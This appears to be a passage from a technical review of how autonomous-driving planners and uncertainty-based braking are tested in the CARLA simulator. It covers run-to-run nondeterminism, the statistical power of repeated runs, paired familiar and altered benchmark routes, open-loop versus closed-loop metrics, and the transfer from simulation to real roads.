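Two of the five runs started from the same command. They matched until a collision, and then the physics engine, which calculates how objects move, gave different results. CARLA's deterministic mode controls how the other cars decide to drive, so it may not help after cars collide.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that when scenes with cars and pedestrians were repeated, their paths differed by up to 59 cm between runs, which can turn a near miss into a crash. The paths stayed within 1 cm only if the computer ran at 75% of capacity or less and the run ended at the first collision. An ensemble needs more computing power than a single network, so it could make the results less repeatable if it shares a computer with the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test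 Executions* (2026) lists rounding, event timing and the neural network's varying run time among the possible causes of such differences for a mobile robot.

### What 27 runs can establish

Wintel and colleagues evaluated each version of EnDfuser 27 times, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the runs were independent, the standard errors of one average and of the difference between two averages would be

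$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{2} \times 0.96 \approx 1.4.$$

The 95% interval for a difference is then about ±2.7 points. Each version would need about 136 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.7 points, the size of EnDfuser's gain on LAV.

But the 27 runs came from only three trained networks, each evaluated nine times. If one network happened to learn to brake late, all nine of its runs share that habit. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between trained networks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeated runs of one network. The variance of the average is

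$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{27}.$$

Wintel and colleagues give only the combined spread, so the true standard error depends on an unknown split:

| Share of variance between networks | Standard error of an average | Standard error of a difference | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 27 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3 |

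More repetitions reduce only the second term. With a 20% share, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 1.3 points, and only training more networks would lower it. But a braking rule needs no retraining, so researchers can test the same networks with and without it, which largely cancels out the differences between them. Three networks still provide little evidence of how much a fourth would benefit.

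*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that published Bench2Drive scores typically come from one run, and that a single program's score varies by about 5 points between runs. If those 5 points are a standard deviation, a gap of up to 14 points between two such scores could be due to chance. The 12.9 points that Shi and colleagues gained by keeping four interpretations of a scene would fall just inside that range if each score came from one run. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

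Repeated runs take a lot of time. CARLA scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). At that rate, 136 runs of one scenario would take about 29 hours, and a benchmark has dozens of scenarios. Wintel and colleagues say they haven't yet compared EnDfuser with older uncertainty methods because of the computing required.

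### Familiar scenes and altered ones

Gerstenecker and colleagues reduced the effect of route difficulty by comparing each program with itself. They built 100 pairs of short routes in Town13, a large CARLA town. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a targeted change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a parked car at an odd angle. If a bend is hard for a program, it is hard on both routes, so much of that difficulty cancels out. Each program drove every route with three seeds:

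| Program | Input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −7.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −8.7 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −6.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −14.0 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −27.0 |
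| Rule-based expert | True state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.7 |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the seven trained programs' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to each program's rate on familiar routes. The average fall was 15 percentage points. Such a fall may not show up in the driving score. TCP's score barely changed (24.7 to 24.5), although TCP had a fifth fewer successful drives.

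The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into a single score and analysed the four best programs in more detail. The combined score fell by 7% when the car had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when it needed a new kind of behaviour. When a wall blocked the road, the score fell from about 100 to zero for all four programs. Most of the walls carried a photograph of a road, which can fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also failed to react despite its lidar.

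The 54% reflects differences in the driving task as well as unfamiliarity. For blocked roads and walls, the matching familiar route has no obstacle, so the comparison is between following an open road and stopping for a hazard. The expert's 95% shows that the altered routes are solvable, although the researchers had extended the expert's rules to handle them.

### Has anyone tested an uncertainty method on Fail2Drive?

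Gerstenecker and colleagues found that in unfamiliar scenes the programs mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. An uncertainty alarm should help here, but none of the programs in their comparison had a separate one. TransFuser++ comes closest, because it can slow down when its speed probabilities are spread out. But on one blocked road it detected the vehicle ahead, predicted full speed anyway and crashed.

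The conformal collision monitor of Marques and colleagues used Fail2Drive scenarios, but its alarms did not affect the driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a monitor that does take control. A separate detector finds road users and obstacles, and fixed rules then check each planned path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as braking or reversing, and the same rules check it. This improved driving scores and success rates for all three planners tested, mainly by avoiding collisions, though in some of those cases the car stopped and did not recover. The monitor is triggered by mistakes in the plan rather than by model uncertainty. *AutoAgent0* also adds newly trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, which may explain part of the gain, and compares runtime monitors on 160 Fail2Drive routes not used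 for calibration.

Training can also teach a car to stop. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a program on situations that arose in its own driving shortly before an expert would have taken over. On the altered routes, the program's success rate was about 11 points higher than SimLingo's. It also stopped at fully blocked roads, which were not in its training data.

Fail2Drive is suitable for testing uncertainty-based braking because the car should stop on some routes but not on others. On a blocked road, the obstacle disappears after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still finish. On other routes, a construction site stands in the next lane, and the car should drive on. Unlike CARNOVEL, from Filos and colleagues, the benchmark has no detection score, so researchers would have to record the uncertainty themselves.

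### When stopping lowers the score

When the gap between Bulat's two parked cars was too narrow, SimLingo drove into them and scored 52.2, while the programs that always stopped scored 37.8 to 40.6. Stopping after 40% of a route earns 40 points, but hitting one car and finishing the route can earn 60. A perfect uncertainty alarm that made SimLingo stop like the others would have lowered its score by roughly 12 to 14 points.

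Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with a failure-boundary profile. They narrowed the gap in steps from 3.64 m to zero, with three runs per program at each of 12 widths. For each width they measured commitment, the share of runs in which the car tried to pass, and competence, the share in which it passed without contact. The boundary is the width at which each share crosses one half:

| Program | Tries to pass from | Passes cleanly from |
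|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m |

An uncertainty estimate could help at widths where a program tries to pass but can't do so cleanly. A good estimate would make SimLingo stop at widths below about 3.4 m and drive on at larger ones. A poor estimate might also prevent every collision with the parked cars, by making SimLingo stop at every width. The profile distinguishes these two outcomes, but some of its boundaries are imprecise because there are only three runs per width. For example, the 95% interval for TFv6's commitment boundary is 2.59 to 3.06 m.

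The driving score can also be higher for hitting an obstacle than for staying behind it, even when there is room to pass. In another test, a vending machine stood partly in the lane. The expert hit it in all 36 runs and averaged 63.5 points. TransFuser++ passed cleanly eight times, stayed behind the machine 25 times and hit it three times, but averaged 50.8. Staying behind was overcautious but safer than hitting the machine.

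Decision accuracy, the average of the clean-pass and correct-stop rates, can also rise when a system becomes less cautious. Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot in another simulator, and its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. It passed through every gap that was wide enough, but no longer stopped at any that were too narrow. Studies of uncertainty-based braking should therefore report correct and unnecessary stops separately.

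### Tests on recorded frames

Open-loop tests avoid CARLA's run-to-run noise and cost far less. To see whether they predict closed-loop results, Wang and colleagues compared published scores for the same planners on both kinds of test:

| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM overall score | 8 | 0.90 |
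| NAVSIM progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM collision avoidance | 8 | 0.45 |

For distance, where lower is better, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. The values in the paper's table give about −0.14 instead of −0.36, which is even weaker. NAVSIM's overall score ranks the planners much better, but with only eight planners the correlations are uncertain. Their 95% intervals run from roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall score and from −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance. All eight planners also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so there is little difference to rank them by.

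Of the eight planners, SafeDrive was best at avoiding collisions, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. But they also say that the scoring rules used here measure speed separately and allow more time, so the cause remains unclear. The choice of rules matters for any method that brakes often. For example, Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 when slow driving is penalized and 73.9 under the more lenient rules.

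Wang and colleagues compared measures of driving, but uncertainty estimates face a similar problem. An estimate may rank recorded frames well and still fail once the car has drifted into positions the expert never reached. An alarm can also be correct but come too late for the car to brake. Open-loop results can also understate a method's benefit, since DriveMind's use of several interpretations helped much less on NAVSIM than in closed-loop driving.

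### From the simulator to the road

Even a change of simulator can reverse a result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping network drove the same road in three simulators, none of them CARLA. It failed in two and succeeded in the third.

A distribution shift may be easier to detect in CARLA than on a real road. CARLA's standard scenes reuse a small set of objects, so normal frames look alike and an unfamiliar one can stand out. Real streets vary more, which could cause more false alarms. Suppose the uncertainty in harmless frames is normally distributed, and researchers set a threshold that 1% of these frames exceed in the simulator. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large on the road and the mean is the same, about 6% of harmless frames exceed the threshold. At one reading per second, false alarms rise from 36 to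 about 218 per hour.

Other shifts may be harder to detect in CARLA. Many of Fail2Drive's new obstacles have a similar visual style to CARLA's standard objects because they come from the same source. The driving programs often failed to avoid them, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible. Simulated sensor noise tends to be simpler than the effects of real dirt on a lens or low sun, so an uncertainty estimate that works in CARLA may never have been tested on the faults it would need to detect.

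Scripted traffic can make a network too confident. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did so in Fail2Drive. The members of an ensemble trained on the standard scenarios could all predict that ordinary cars will give way, so their disagreement would stay low just before a crash.

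Some researchers use one simulated condition to stand in for the real world. Tai and colleagues considered their test in heavy rain about as hard as moving between real and simulated images. But the rainy scenes came from the same simulator as the training scenes, with the same style of cars, buildings and roads. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2024) presents a tool that makes CARLA's images look more realistic, but more realistic images don't make the traffic behave more realistically.

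The most direct comparison comes from *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). The researchers calibrated an image-recognition model on CARLA images with conformal prediction, then compared its confidence in correct answers on simulated and real images. The distributions were similar, and the researchers conclude that the calibration carries over to real driving scenes. That conclusion is too strong if the comparison includes only images the model recognized correctly, because a model can be equally confident in its correct answers in both settings and still make more mistakes on real images. The test also covered only object recognition, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rises before a crash.

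The evidence for driving planners is even more indirect. Filos and colleagues tested robust imitative planning on real nuScenes recordings, but they measured the accuracy of the plans, not whether the uncertainty predicted failures. No published study appears to compare the same driving network's crash warnings in CARLA and on real roads.

### What a simulator makes possible

Researchers can stage, repeat and count crashes in CARLA. They can also replace a pedestrian with an animal while keeping the road and traffic setup the same, which no fleet of test cars could do. But they have to check that the simulator produced the scene they intended. Bulat and colleagues tried 23 objects for one series of tests, and seven passed every geometric check but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In another scene, a vending machine fell over before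 any car arrived. Unless researchers check for such faults, a benchmark could count them as driving errors.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness on real roads. The claim of necessity is too strong for networks trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because its images look artificial. The argument is stronger for programs trained in CARLA. PlanT 2.0 received the true position of every object, but its score in one construction scene fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. More realistic images would not fix this failure, because image quality did not cause it.
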